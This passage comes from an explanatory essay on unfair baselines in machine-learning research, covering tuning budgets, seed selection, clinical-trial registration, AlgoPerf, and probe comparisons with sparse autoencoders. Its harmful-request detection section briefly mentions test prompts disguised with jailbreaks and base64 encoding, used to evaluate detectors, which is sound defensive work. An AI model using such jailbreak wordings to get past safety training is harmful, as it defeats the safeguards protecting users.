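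*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) found the opposite trend for other optimisers. Earlier papers had claimed that these optimisers trained models 1.4 to 2 times faster than the standard one. The speedup was smaller against a well-tuned standard optimiser, and it shrank to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. A team therefore can't tune a baseline at one model size and assume that the result holds at another.

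Tuning the control can even reverse a result. On one image network in *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026), a scheme that gives layers different learning rates beat an untuned control by 3.4 points but lost to a tuned one by 2.4.

When a team tunes several algorithms to compare them, the scores may level off before the ranking is right. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, tried up to 200 settings for each of ten algorithms that learn to control robots or play games from recorded behaviour. Most of the improvement on the control tasks came within the first 25 to 50 settings, which they recommend as a practical budget, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle.

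### Tuning on the test set

Many researchers choose settings by their scores on the test set, as most of the metric-learning papers did. The winning score is then inflated by any luck that helped it win. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the item's value.

The problem has become more common because people now use software to search for the best prompt for a language model. The software scores each candidate prompt on benchmark questions, and the team reports the winner's score on the same questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this the winner's curse in adaptive benchmarking. Its correction, SIREN, freezes the shortlist of candidates after the search ends, then randomly splits a set of questions that the search never used into two halves. It uses one half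 to decide how much weight each candidate gets, scores the weighted choice on the other half, and averages the result over ten such splits.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on maths and law questions with eleven open models. The best candidate's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. The first figure probably overstates how much a score is inflated by choosing and scoring candidates on the same questions. SIREN's weights hardly depend on the scores. Two candidates that score 30% and 34%, for example, get weights of 49% and 51%. The reference value is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and the best candidate may really be better than average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap partly reflects this difference between the two rules. They also ran a version that picks the single best candidate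 on one half of the questions and scores it on the other. Its results were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when the same questions were used for both, which is a better estimate of the inflation.

The top score on a public leaderboard tends to be too high even if no team does anything wrong, because it is the highest of many noisy scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this inflation by resampling. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they draw 268 tasks at random with replacement, find the model that scores highest on them, and measure how far that score exceeds the model's score on all 500. They average this excess over 5,000 draws and multiply it by √(268/500), because a smaller sample is noisier. The correction lowered the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. They also tested the method on 14 benchmarks by choosing winners on half the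 tasks and rescoring them on the rest. It reduced the average error in the top score from 2.4 points to 0.7.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Those seven may still have been real improvements, since the previous leader's score was inflated as well. But beating the record by half a point is weak evidence that a model is better than the previous leader.

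### Reporting the best of several random seeds

Two runs of the same algorithm with the same settings can give different results, because training involves random choices, such as the network's initial weights. A number called the seed fixes those choices. By the arithmetic above, the best of five runs that differ only in their seeds will be about 1.2 standard deviations better than the average run.

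Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, is especially prone to this. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the difference between the group averages was statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.0016). Papers at the time often used five seeds or fewer, and some reported only the best few runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) graphs two algorithms that look different but turn out to perform the same. Using more runs helps a great deal. In *GEP-PG* (2018), researchers repeatedly compared groups of 20 runs of one algorithm, and on one task they found a false difference at most 5% of the time.

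The same problem has since appeared in work on language models that solve maths problems. A popular test, the 2024 edition of the AIME competition, has only 30 questions, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that a model's score on small tests like this varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Several papers had reported gains from reinforcement learning on a small DeepSeek model, but the improved scores fell within the range that the original model produced. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs.

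More seeds can't make up for poor tuning, though. In 92% of the cases that Omi and colleagues examined, scores varied more between settings than between seeds. A team that runs its baseline twenty times at one bad setting will measure the score at that setting precisely but still underestimate how well the baseline can perform.

### Giving the new method extra data or labels

A method may also beat a baseline because it had more information. For example, some researchers train language models on the models' own answers. One well-known version of this method usually trains on the test problems, though without the correct answers, which puts a baseline that has never seen those problems at a disadvantage.

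Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, compared self-training methods using the same starting model and the same number of training problems, drawn from a separate collection. They also trained another copy of the model on solutions written by a stronger model. That copy improved on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the starting model rarely solved, while the self-trained copies improved on two at most. The stronger model's solutions are the likely reason, because the rest of the set-up was the same. With a less careful comparison, a reader might have credited the training method instead.

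### Copying old baseline numbers

Many researchers copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper, as happened in metric learning, so the score reflects that paper's tuning, software and hardware. Omi and colleagues note that papers in their field have copied scores between different versions of the same simulated task, although the scores aren't comparable. They also found that behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded actions, often ranked near the bottom in published comparisons but around the middle in their own robot-control comparison after tuning.

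Hardware alone can change a language model's score. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran one model on five computer clusters, its score on the AIME questions varied by up to 8 points.

### Leaving out the obvious simple method

The simplest way to get a weak baseline is to omit the strong one. In the study by Omi and colleagues, the best algorithm on Atari games was behaviour cloning trained only on the better recordings, which was also one of the methods that needed the least compute. If they had left it out, a different algorithm would have ranked first.

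*AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026) describes a procedure for measuring how well AI agents speed up the software that runs language models. It reports that one program an agent produced ran 10.6 times faster than a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times faster than the version from which the agent's search started. That version was already about five times as fast as the naive draft, so most of the 10.6-fold speedup existed before the search began. Another program seemed to be 1.44 times faster than the standard one, but it moved 201 megabytes of data where the standard program moved 268. Moving less data explains a factor of 1.33, and better technique only about 1.08.

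Chen also replaced the language model with a program that proposed changes at random. On one task, the random proposals gave a running time of 2.47 milliseconds and the language model's gave 2.48. The control also showed that the language model produced more usable proposals, 11 to 14 of its 20 against 3 of the random ones.

The simple method doesn't always explain the gain. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), AI agents improved machine-learning systems from twenty scientific benchmarks. When researchers limited the same agent to searching over settings, with the same time and hardware, it recovered a small fraction of the improvement. Half of the starting systems were already tuned in their original papers, so the agents' gains probably came from deeper changes.

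### When the comparison is unfair to the new method

The same errors can make a good method look bad. In the first row of the table above, A gets one setting and B gets 50, and A appears 2.2 points worse. Patterson and colleagues warn that an inflated baseline may lead researchers to discard useful ideas. Some researchers argue that SAEs lost a comparison of steering methods partly because of how the test used them.

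Poor settings can damage a method's reputation for years. Researchers have often reported that ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples, makes the model forget more of its earlier abilities than reinforcement learning does. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) describes settings that let fine-tuning match a reinforcement-learning method on a new task with essentially no forgetting.

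The measurement can also be at fault. Xu, Yan and colleagues found that a fixed limit on answer length made their most effective training method look like the most destructive, because training had changed the model's style and the limit cut off answers that might have been right. A test can also be too easy to show which method is better. On Chen's task, every competent program hit the same hardware limit at about 2.5 milliseconds, so a better search could not find a faster program.

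### What a strong baseline requires

The baseline needs the same tuning budget as the new method. Patterson and colleagues suggest, as a minimum, trying the same number of configurations for each. If one method has one setting and the other has two, a team might try six values for the first method and six combinations for the second, pairing three values of one setting with two of the other. But equal numbers don't guarantee a fair range. *Muon-C* (2026) describes a new optimiser that still won when every optimiser was tried at the same ten learning rates. On the larger of two image datasets, its error score was 12.0, against 13.2 for the closest rival, but the rival did best at the highest of the ten rates and might have done better at a higher one. On the smaller dataset, both optimisers did best at rates between the lowest and highest tried, so the narrower win there, 3.42 to 3.54, is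 more convincing.

Both methods should also get the same information, including training data, labels and any knowledge of the test. If the new method depends on extra data, the team should try to give that data to the baseline too, as Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did when they put the foundation models' descriptions of genes into a linear model. The team should also state how much labour and computing each method took to tune and run.

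The hardest part of making a fair comparison is finding someone who wants the baseline to win. Patterson and colleagues describe a "designer's curse", in which inventors have spent months learning how to get the best from their own method and don't know the baseline nearly as well. They illustrate it with a standard game-playing algorithm that looked poor on a simulated lunar landing until they retuned it. A team can test on tasks for which the baseline's inventors have already tuned it, or ask an expert in the baseline to run it. It can also handicap the new method, for example by giving it a smaller network, and see whether it still wins.

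No single baseline is enough, because each one tests for a different mistake. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier paper about a program that played the card game hearts, for which a reviewer asked how the program did against random play. Adding that comparison showed that the program and its rivals were all strong. The table orders baselines from trivial to expert, using harmful-request detection as the example.

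| Baseline | Example | What a win over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Flag requests at random, or flag none | The method has learned something |
| Simple rule | Flag requests that contain words from a list | The task needs more than a word list |
| Standard method, untuned | A linear probe with its software's default settings | Very little, since tuning alone could explain the win |
| Standard method, tuned | A linear probe with the same data and tuning budget | The gain doesn't come from tuning or extra data |
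| Expert | The best detector a specialist in probes can build at a stated cost | The gain doesn't come from the team's inexperience with the baseline |

Patterson and colleagues also suggest adding an oracle, a method given information that no real competitor would have. Its score shows how much room for improvement is left.

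## What rules did fields adopt, and did they work?

A team can choose to tune its baselines well, but readers can rarely check whether it did, and a team that skips the work will tend to report a larger gain. Several fields have responded with rules for everyone. Medicine, psychology and genetics had a problem closely related to weak baselines. Researchers measured many things and reported whichever came out best, much as the inventor of a method might try fifty settings and report the top score.

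### Registering clinical trials

A heart-disease trial can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, strokes, blood pressure and artery width. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome. If the researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that the drug appears to work on at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

To remedy this, researchers enter each trial in a public registry before it starts and name its primary outcome, the one by which they will judge the treatment. The largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Since 2005 many leading medical journals have required registration by the time the first patient enrols.

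*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large drug and dietary supplement trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
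| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their researchers had been free to treat those measures as primary outcomes, 48% to 56% of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier 57%. The range depends on whether the twelve include the two trials that succeeded on their primary outcome.

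Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed around 2000. They could dismiss some rival explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly moved (60% before, 64% after), and nearly all the treatments were established ones, so a shortage of good new drugs probably didn't cause the change. They take two other explanations more seriously. Routine heart care had improved, which left a new treatment less to add, and the institute was more closely involved in running the later trials.

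The trials' primary outcomes also changed. Roughly half of the earlier trials used a measurement such as blood pressure or artery width, while 21 of the 25 later ones used deaths or illness. This doesn't account for the fall in successes, because among trials that used deaths or illness, successes still fell from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21. A bigger difficulty is that 18 of the 25 later trials had funding before the registry opened, so most of them probably registered after they had begun. Registration may have stopped their researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have influenced how they designed the trials.

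*Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) examined p-values from 4,810 drug trials, some preregistered (registered by their start date) and some registered later. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme if the drug made no difference, and by convention a result counts as significant if its p-value is below 5%. If researchers rework near misses until they pass, or leave them out, there will be a surplus of results just below 5%. Only the late-registered trials had such a surplus on their primary outcomes. The difference remained when Decker and Ottaviani compared trials by the same sponsor, although a sponsor might still register its more careful trials earlier.

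*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials of it against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the pairs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker paid for the trial. Most of the gap arose because unfavourable trials went unpublished. The gap shrank after journals began to require registration in 2005, though other transparency rules changed in the same period.

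Fang, Gordon and Humphreys, cited by Decker and Ottaviani, found no sign that the journals' requirement reduced publication bias. Still, three different kinds of comparison favour registration, and it probably did reduce selective reporting in medicine. Registration's contribution to the fall from 57% to 8% is unknown.

### Preregistration that nobody checks

Psychologists and economists adopted a looser version. A psychologist who preregisters a study posts a time-stamped plan of the hypotheses and analysis online before collecting data. Nobody has to approve the plan, and often nobody compares it with the finished paper.

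The evidence for this is weaker than for trial registration. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, note that studies showing a benefit had usually mixed ordinary preregistration with a stricter format. They know of one exception, by van den Akker and colleagues, who matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The share of positive results was 69% with preregistration and 68% without. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could have hidden a drop in false positives, but adjusting for sample size did not change the result.

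One reason may be that many plans are vague. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in leading economics journals. Economists can register a trial without saying how they will analyse it, and only 44 of the 83 preregistered articles had a detailed analysis plan. Registration alone made no difference to the signs of selective reporting around the 5% significance threshold, but articles with a detailed plan showed fewer of these signs.

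That seems to conflict with the result for drug trials, since few ClinicalTrials.gov entries contain a full analysis plan either. A likely explanation is that medical trials have more standard outcomes. Once a psychiatrist has named a standard depression scale as the primary outcome, little choice remains. An economist who has registered only a broad question can still choose among many measures and models.

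Researchers also depart from their plans. Van den Akker and colleagues (2023), in *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology*, compared 459 preregistrations with the published articles. They found that 52% of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, 57% added one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction. Peter Clayson's team found much the same in research on brain waves, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. Of 92 published papers with a registered plan, 15 followed it completely. Clayson thinks busy researchers rarely prioritize reporting small deviations, and he doesn't suspect fraud. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) argue in *Comparing dream to reality* that following the plan is not always possible or even desirable, but that readers need to know when researchers depart from it.

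Brodeur and colleagues suggest that economists could require an analysis plan in every preregistration and set standards for how detailed it must be. They acknowledge that compulsory plans might not bring the same benefit. The economists who wrote detailed plans did so by choice and may have been more careful anyway. If everybody had to file a plan, many might write as little as the rules allowed.

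### Accepting papers before the results exist

In a registered report, researchers send a journal their introduction and methods before they collect data. Reviewers can ask for changes to the design, and if they are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. Once the study is done, reviewers check that the researchers did what they proposed. This gives researchers less reason to hunt for a positive result and stops journals from rejecting a paper because its result is negative.

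*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 standard psychology papers. The data supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard papers.

An obvious objection is that researchers may send their riskier hypotheses to this format, including replications of findings they already doubt. Why struggle to publish a negative result if a journal will promise to take it in advance? This could well explain part of the gap, but some arithmetic shows that it can't explain all of it. Suppose studies detect 90% of real effects and wrongly report 5% of absent ones. If 46% of the hypotheses are true, the share of positive results is

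0.46 × 0.90 + 0.54 × 0.05 = 0.44

which matches the registered reports. If *every* hypothesis were true, the share would still be only 90%. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would have to test almost nothing but true hypotheses with studies that almost never miss, and their samples are usually too small for that. So the standard literature must be selective, even if registered reports do contain riskier ideas.

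O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched the two kinds of paper more closely and still found that registered reports supported fewer hypotheses. But nobody has assigned researchers to the format at random. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of the work in psychology, describes the evidence as limited. The Center for Open Science's *Registered Revisions Project* may provide better evidence. Its participating journals are running randomised trials of a related policy, in which editors judge a plan for additional work before the results are in.

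### A stricter threshold in genetics

Geneticists changed their standard of proof. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers looking for genes for depression usually picked a candidate gene, one with a plausible link to the illness, and compared its variants in a few hundred people. The favourite was a gene that helps transport serotonin, the chemical many antidepressants act on. According to *Major Depressive Disorder*, a review of the illness's biology, more than 1,500 studies examined over 200 candidate genes, with conflicting results.

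The samples in candidate-gene studies were far too small. The strongest single variant found by 2018 raises the odds of depression by 4.4%. Detecting an effect that small takes about 34,100 people, even with the ordinary 5% significance threshold and a one-in-five risk of missing it. Candidate-gene studies from 2000 to 2009 that also considered people's environments had a median of 345 participants. Yet 96% of the new findings they reported were significant, compared with 27% of attempts to repeat earlier findings.

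Their successors, genome-wide association studies, test common variants across all the chromosomes without favouring any gene. This amounts to about a million independent tests, which would produce about 50,000 false discoveries at the 5% threshold if none of the variants had an effect. Geneticists therefore divide 0.05 by a million and accept a variant only if its p-value is below 0.00000005, which keeps the chance of any false discovery in the whole study at about 5%. They also expect the association to appear again in a separate group of people. Most laboratories could not recruit enough participants alone, so they pooled their data.

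Border and colleagues tested 18 of the best-known candidate genes for depression and found little evidence that they mattered, according to *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* (2023). The samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. One variant passed a lenient threshold, with an effect of about 2% on symptom scores, and one gene stood out in one dataset but not in another.

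Defenders of candidate genes had argued that huge studies measure depression too crudely to find such effects. Border and colleagues simulated this measurement error and found that their samples would almost certainly have revealed effects as large as the ones the early studies could detect, even if half of the diagnoses had been assigned at random. They also checked 16 variants that had passed the genome-wide threshold elsewhere, and three replicated in a new sample. They had expected between two and seven, because even a sample this size would often miss effects so small.

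The new standard clearly changed which findings geneticists believe, but it didn't stop candidate-gene studies. An advisory panel of the US National Institute of Mental Health recommended that researchers abandon such studies of psychiatric conditions, yet the 2023 paper on relaxin-3 is one. The paper concludes that its results are another reason to prefer the genome-wide approach.

### Equal tuning budgets and hidden tests

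In machine learning, the closest thing to a rule against weak baselines is a competition called AlgoPerf. Dahl and colleagues (2023) designed it, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, to end what they call a "cycle of hype and abandonment" in methods for training neural networks. Each method must train eight networks to a fixed level of performance on the same hardware, and the fastest wins.

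Entrants can't tune their methods by hand. In the main contest, they submit one range of settings in advance for all tasks. The organisers try five combinations from that range and keep the fastest. They repeat this five times with different random seeds and use the median time. In the other contest, a method has to tune itself during the timed run. An inventor's skill at choosing settings therefore helps only if they can write it into the entry. The baseline, a version of the widely used Adam method, has the same budget, and the organisers tuned it separately for each contest.

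*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results. Ten teams submitted 18 entries. In the main contest, five entries beat the baseline, and the winner, Distributed Shampoo, trained networks about 28% faster on average. In the self-tuning contest, only the winner beat the baseline, by about 8%. These gains are more believable than most published ones because the people who measured them did not choose the settings after seeing the scores. No entry reached the target on all eight tasks, and the winners stood out mainly for being reliable.

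A fair comparison required more than equal budgets. Entrants could use either of two popular software packages. Before the organisers improved the code, the same task could run up to 60% slower in one than in the other, which would have hidden the difference between most of the methods. Scoring the entries also took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics processors each, or more than five years on a single machine.

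Hiding the test set is a cheaper and much older rule. The organisers of a contest keep the answers secret, so entrants can't choose settings by looking at the final score, as most of the metric-learning papers had done. The Netflix Prize worked this way. AlgoPerf went further and held back whole tasks, which the organisers created by altering the public ones after entries had closed. Without these tasks, only two entries would have swapped places in the ranking. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend dropping them because of the cost, though they admit that the prospect of hidden tasks may have discouraged teams from tailoring their entries to the public ones. Hiding the test set also doesn't fix the problem of neglected baselines, because an old method entered with bad settings will still score badly.

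### Checklists and living leaderboards

Large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS require authors to fill in a checklist covering details such as how they chose their settings. Evidence on whether this has changed results is hard to find, but medicine and neuroscience offer some guidance. Medical reporting standards call for a diagram that accounts for every participant. Kaplan and Irvin found one in 5 of the 30 earlier trials they examined and 14 of the 25 later ones, so reporting improved but remained patchy. Clayson found that brain-wave papers published between 2011 and 2017 included 63% of the details that their field's guidelines recommend. A checklist can make a weak baseline easier to spot, since authors may have to state that they used its default settings, but it doesn't stop them from publishing the comparison.

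Leaderboards address the habit of reporting a weak baseline, whether copied or badly re-run, when a better result for it is already in print. In November 2026 Ritzert presented *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, a public record that software updates by extracting results from new papers. Graph learning deals with linked items, such as papers that cite one another or the atoms in a molecule. The record covered 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of those papers, at least one result was significantly worse than one another paper had already reported for the same method.

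Readers can easily infer too much from this figure. The papers average about 31 results each, so if just 3.5% of results had this fault, scattered at random, two thirds of papers would contain at least one. The best recorded value is also partly due to luck, as any top score is, and the statistical tests did not correct for the number of comparisons. Some of the results may not be comparable either, because papers test the same method in different ways.

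The size of the differences is more worrying. Suppose a paper gives a baseline a score of 70, another paper had got 76 from it, and the record for any method is 80. The better value closes six tenths of the gap to the record. Ritzert found that it closed at least half of the gap in 38.5% of cases. Many papers also neglect the simplest baseline of all, a plain network that ignores the links between items. On one small dataset of web pages, the best known score for such a network beat every graph method reported in 57.3% of the papers. (That comparison includes scores published after some of the papers.)

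Leaderboards may help, since better values were missing less often for a group of datasets that already had one, maintained by hand. But they were also missing less often for another fairly new group, so the age of the datasets may be part of the reason. Ritzert's own leaderboard is too recent to have changed anyone's behaviour.

### Which rules bind

A rule is more likely to change results when somebody other than the researcher checks it and ignoring it has a cost.

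| Rule | Who checks | Usual cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | Journal editors, using a public date stamp | Leading medical journals reject the paper |
| Preregistration alone | Often nobody | None |
| Registered report | Reviewers, before and after the study | The journal can withdraw its promise to publish |
| Genome-wide threshold and replication | Reviewers and other geneticists | Geneticists disregard the finding |
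| Equal tuning budget | Organisers, who run every entry | No score |
| Hidden test set | Organisers, who hold the answers | No score |
| Reporting checklist | Reviewers, with varying care | Little or none |
| Living leaderboard | Any reader who looks | Possible embarrassment |

Preregistration on its own and reporting checklists are close to formalities in most fields. They may still help a conscientious team think ahead, and the larger samples in preregistered psychology studies suggest that they sometimes do. Trial registration does constrain researchers, even though US law allows them to register up to 21 days after a trial starts and to edit the entry later. The registry keeps every version, and a company that wants its trial published in a leading journal can't register late.

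Of the rules in the table, only the equal tuning budget requires researchers to give the baseline a fair chance. The rules from medicine and psychology prevent them from choosing a flattering result afterwards, which is a different fault. A team could register a comparison between its new method and a badly tuned old one, follow the plan exactly, and report a gain that comes entirely from the difference in tuning.

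## Did sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

In 2024 and 2025, several teams compared SAEs with simpler methods on two jobs: detecting a concept in a model's activations and steering a model toward one. Unlike in AlgoPerf, no outside organiser enforced equal tuning budgets, so the fairness of each comparison depended on the team that ran it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who had helped build and release SAEs at Google DeepMind, worked on both of the main detection studies. They had reason to hope that SAEs would win, which makes the SAEs' losses more believable, but because they worked on both studies, the two are not fully independent.

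### Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind did not expect an SAE to beat a linear probe on familiar data, because only the probe learns from labels. They thought the SAE might do better on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can use every neuron, so it has many ways to fit incidental patterns in the training data, such as a difference in punctuation between harmful and harmless examples. If SAE latents match the concepts a model uses, a probe limited to a few latents should pick out ideas like danger or violence and ignore the incidental patterns.

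They tested this on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters. The task was to flag requests from users who wanted to do harm, whether or not the model would have complied. The harmful and harmless requests came from different public collections. The team disguised some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's safety training. It also put harmful-looking text inside innocuous tasks, such as counting the words in a passage. The team used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from different collections and used different jailbreaks and innocuous tasks.

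The score was AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution examples.

The SAE probes did worse. A probe that used a single latent could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 latents could, and it was nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind. But its score dropped on the out-of-distribution examples, while the linear probe's score hardly changed. This was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

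Smith and colleagues tried to improve the SAEs before accepting the result. The original SAEs were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts. The team trained them further on real chat responses, which closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs on chat data alone worked about as well. Two ways of choosing the latents also gave similar results.

Another experiment suggests that the SAEs fell short by losing information that matters mainly in unfamiliar cases. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x. With the original SAEs, this lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the out-of-distribution examples, where the probe went from misranking about one pair in a thousand to about one in twenty. A test on familiar data alone would have missed nearly all of this loss.

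The team considered several explanations:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to describe it. It may also depend on the labellers' judgement, though it would then be surprising that a linear probe generalised so well.
- The relevant concepts may be simple, but the SAE may have learned them badly or missed some of them. Better training might fix this.
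- The dictionary may represent accidental patterns as neatly as relevant concepts, so a probe limited to a few latents has no reason to prefer the relevant ones.

Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of these, and became less sure that even an ideal SAE should win this test. One commenter on their post went further, arguing that the test starts from a human concept, while an SAE is supposed to find the model's own. If the model's concept of harm differs slightly from the labellers', a latent that captures it accurately will lose to a probe fitted to the labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would better test whether latents describe the model, but a team that wants to catch harmful requests still needs to match the labellers' definition.

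The test was also too easy to show an SAE advantage. The linear probe scored 0.999, so an SAE could at best match it. An SAE might have beaten the probe on a harder task. The team did not consider this one loss enough reason to change direction, but it cut back its work on SAEs because other groups were getting similar results.

### A broader test under harder conditions

The largest of those other studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), drew on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks included telling whether a headline had run on the front page, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a named athlete played basketball. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 9B.

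Each SAE probe was a linear classifier trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples. The baselines were five ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression (a standard way to fit a linear probe) and a small neural network. Each baseline was tried with ten settings.

Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to these tools. For each dataset, they picked the baseline with the best validation score, which avoids tuning on the test set, and recorded its test score. Then they added the SAE probes to the list, picked again the same way, and recorded how the test score changed. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The practitioner would choose the SAE probe, and the test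 score would fall by 0.02.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected no gain here, so they tried four harder conditions.

| Condition | Range tested | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few training examples | 2 to 1,024 | No average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive | No average gain |
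| Wrong labels | Up to half flipped at random | No average gain |
| Unfamiliar test data | 8 datasets with altered text | Often worse than logistic regression |

The first three results also held on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. (For wrong labels and unfamiliar data, the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data.)

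One of the altered datasets shows how a readable latent can mislead. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and a latent described as responding to mentions of living rooms did this almost perfectly in English. On French test sentences, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The description was accurate for English text, but a user could easily have assumed it applied in any language.

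A few choices may have worked against the SAEs. The team used the layer of the model where the baselines did best, and it tried only one type of classifier for the SAE probes but five for the baselines. With very few training examples, many methods had perfect validation scores. The team's selection procedure broke these ties in favour of SAE probes, so it often chose them without evidence that they were better. However, even in direct comparisons, which don't depend on the tie-breaking rule, the best SAE probe had a lower average score than logistic regression.

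Newer SAE designs hadn't helped much either. The team compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The later ones did slightly better, but the difference was well within the noise.

The few-example condition matters for alignment because a model that rarely misbehaves provides few examples of misbehavior to train on. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained linear, SAE and other probes on one to ten positive examples to detect spam and dishonest answers. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than only as many negatives as positives, raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05. Anyone who claims that SAEs work better when data is scarce should therefore compare them with a linear probe trained on all the available negatives.

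### The biology classifier and the effect of pooling

An earlier Anthropic study, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024), had found a slight advantage for SAEs. The team trained classifiers on either SAE latents or raw activations to detect dangerous requests about biology. The latents did as well as the raw activations or slightly better on AI-generated test prompts, but the raw activations were slightly ahead on a dataset of human prompts. The latents had their clearest win on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, where they scored 0.96 and the raw activations 0.90. Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat all these findings like early results shared at a lab meeting.

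The difference from the later studies may come from pooling, the way a classifier combines information from different parts of a prompt. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate activation for each one. Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token's activation in their main experiments. Bricken and colleagues took the highest value each latent reached anywhere in the prompt, a method called max-pooling. They did the same for each neuron in the raw activations, which appears to treat latents and neurons equally.

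But max-pooling works much better on latents than on neurons. In the earlier toy model with two neurons, French is (1, 0), code is (−0.5, 0.87) and medicine is (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose one text has a French token and a code token, and a second text has those two and a medical token.

| Text | Highest value of each neuron | Highest value of each latent (French, code, medicine) |
|---|---|---|
| French, code | (1, 0.87) | (1, 1, 0) |
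| French, code, medicine | (1, 0.87) | (1, 1, 1) |

After max-pooling, the two texts have the same neuron values, so a classifier that uses neurons can't detect the medical token, which is clearly visible in the latents. The raw activations contain this information, but taking each neuron's maximum separately discards it.

A better way to pool raw activations is to learn which tokens matter. An attention probe has two learned vectors, q and v, and computes

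score = a₁(v·x₁) + a₂(v·x₂) + … + aₙ(v·xₙ)

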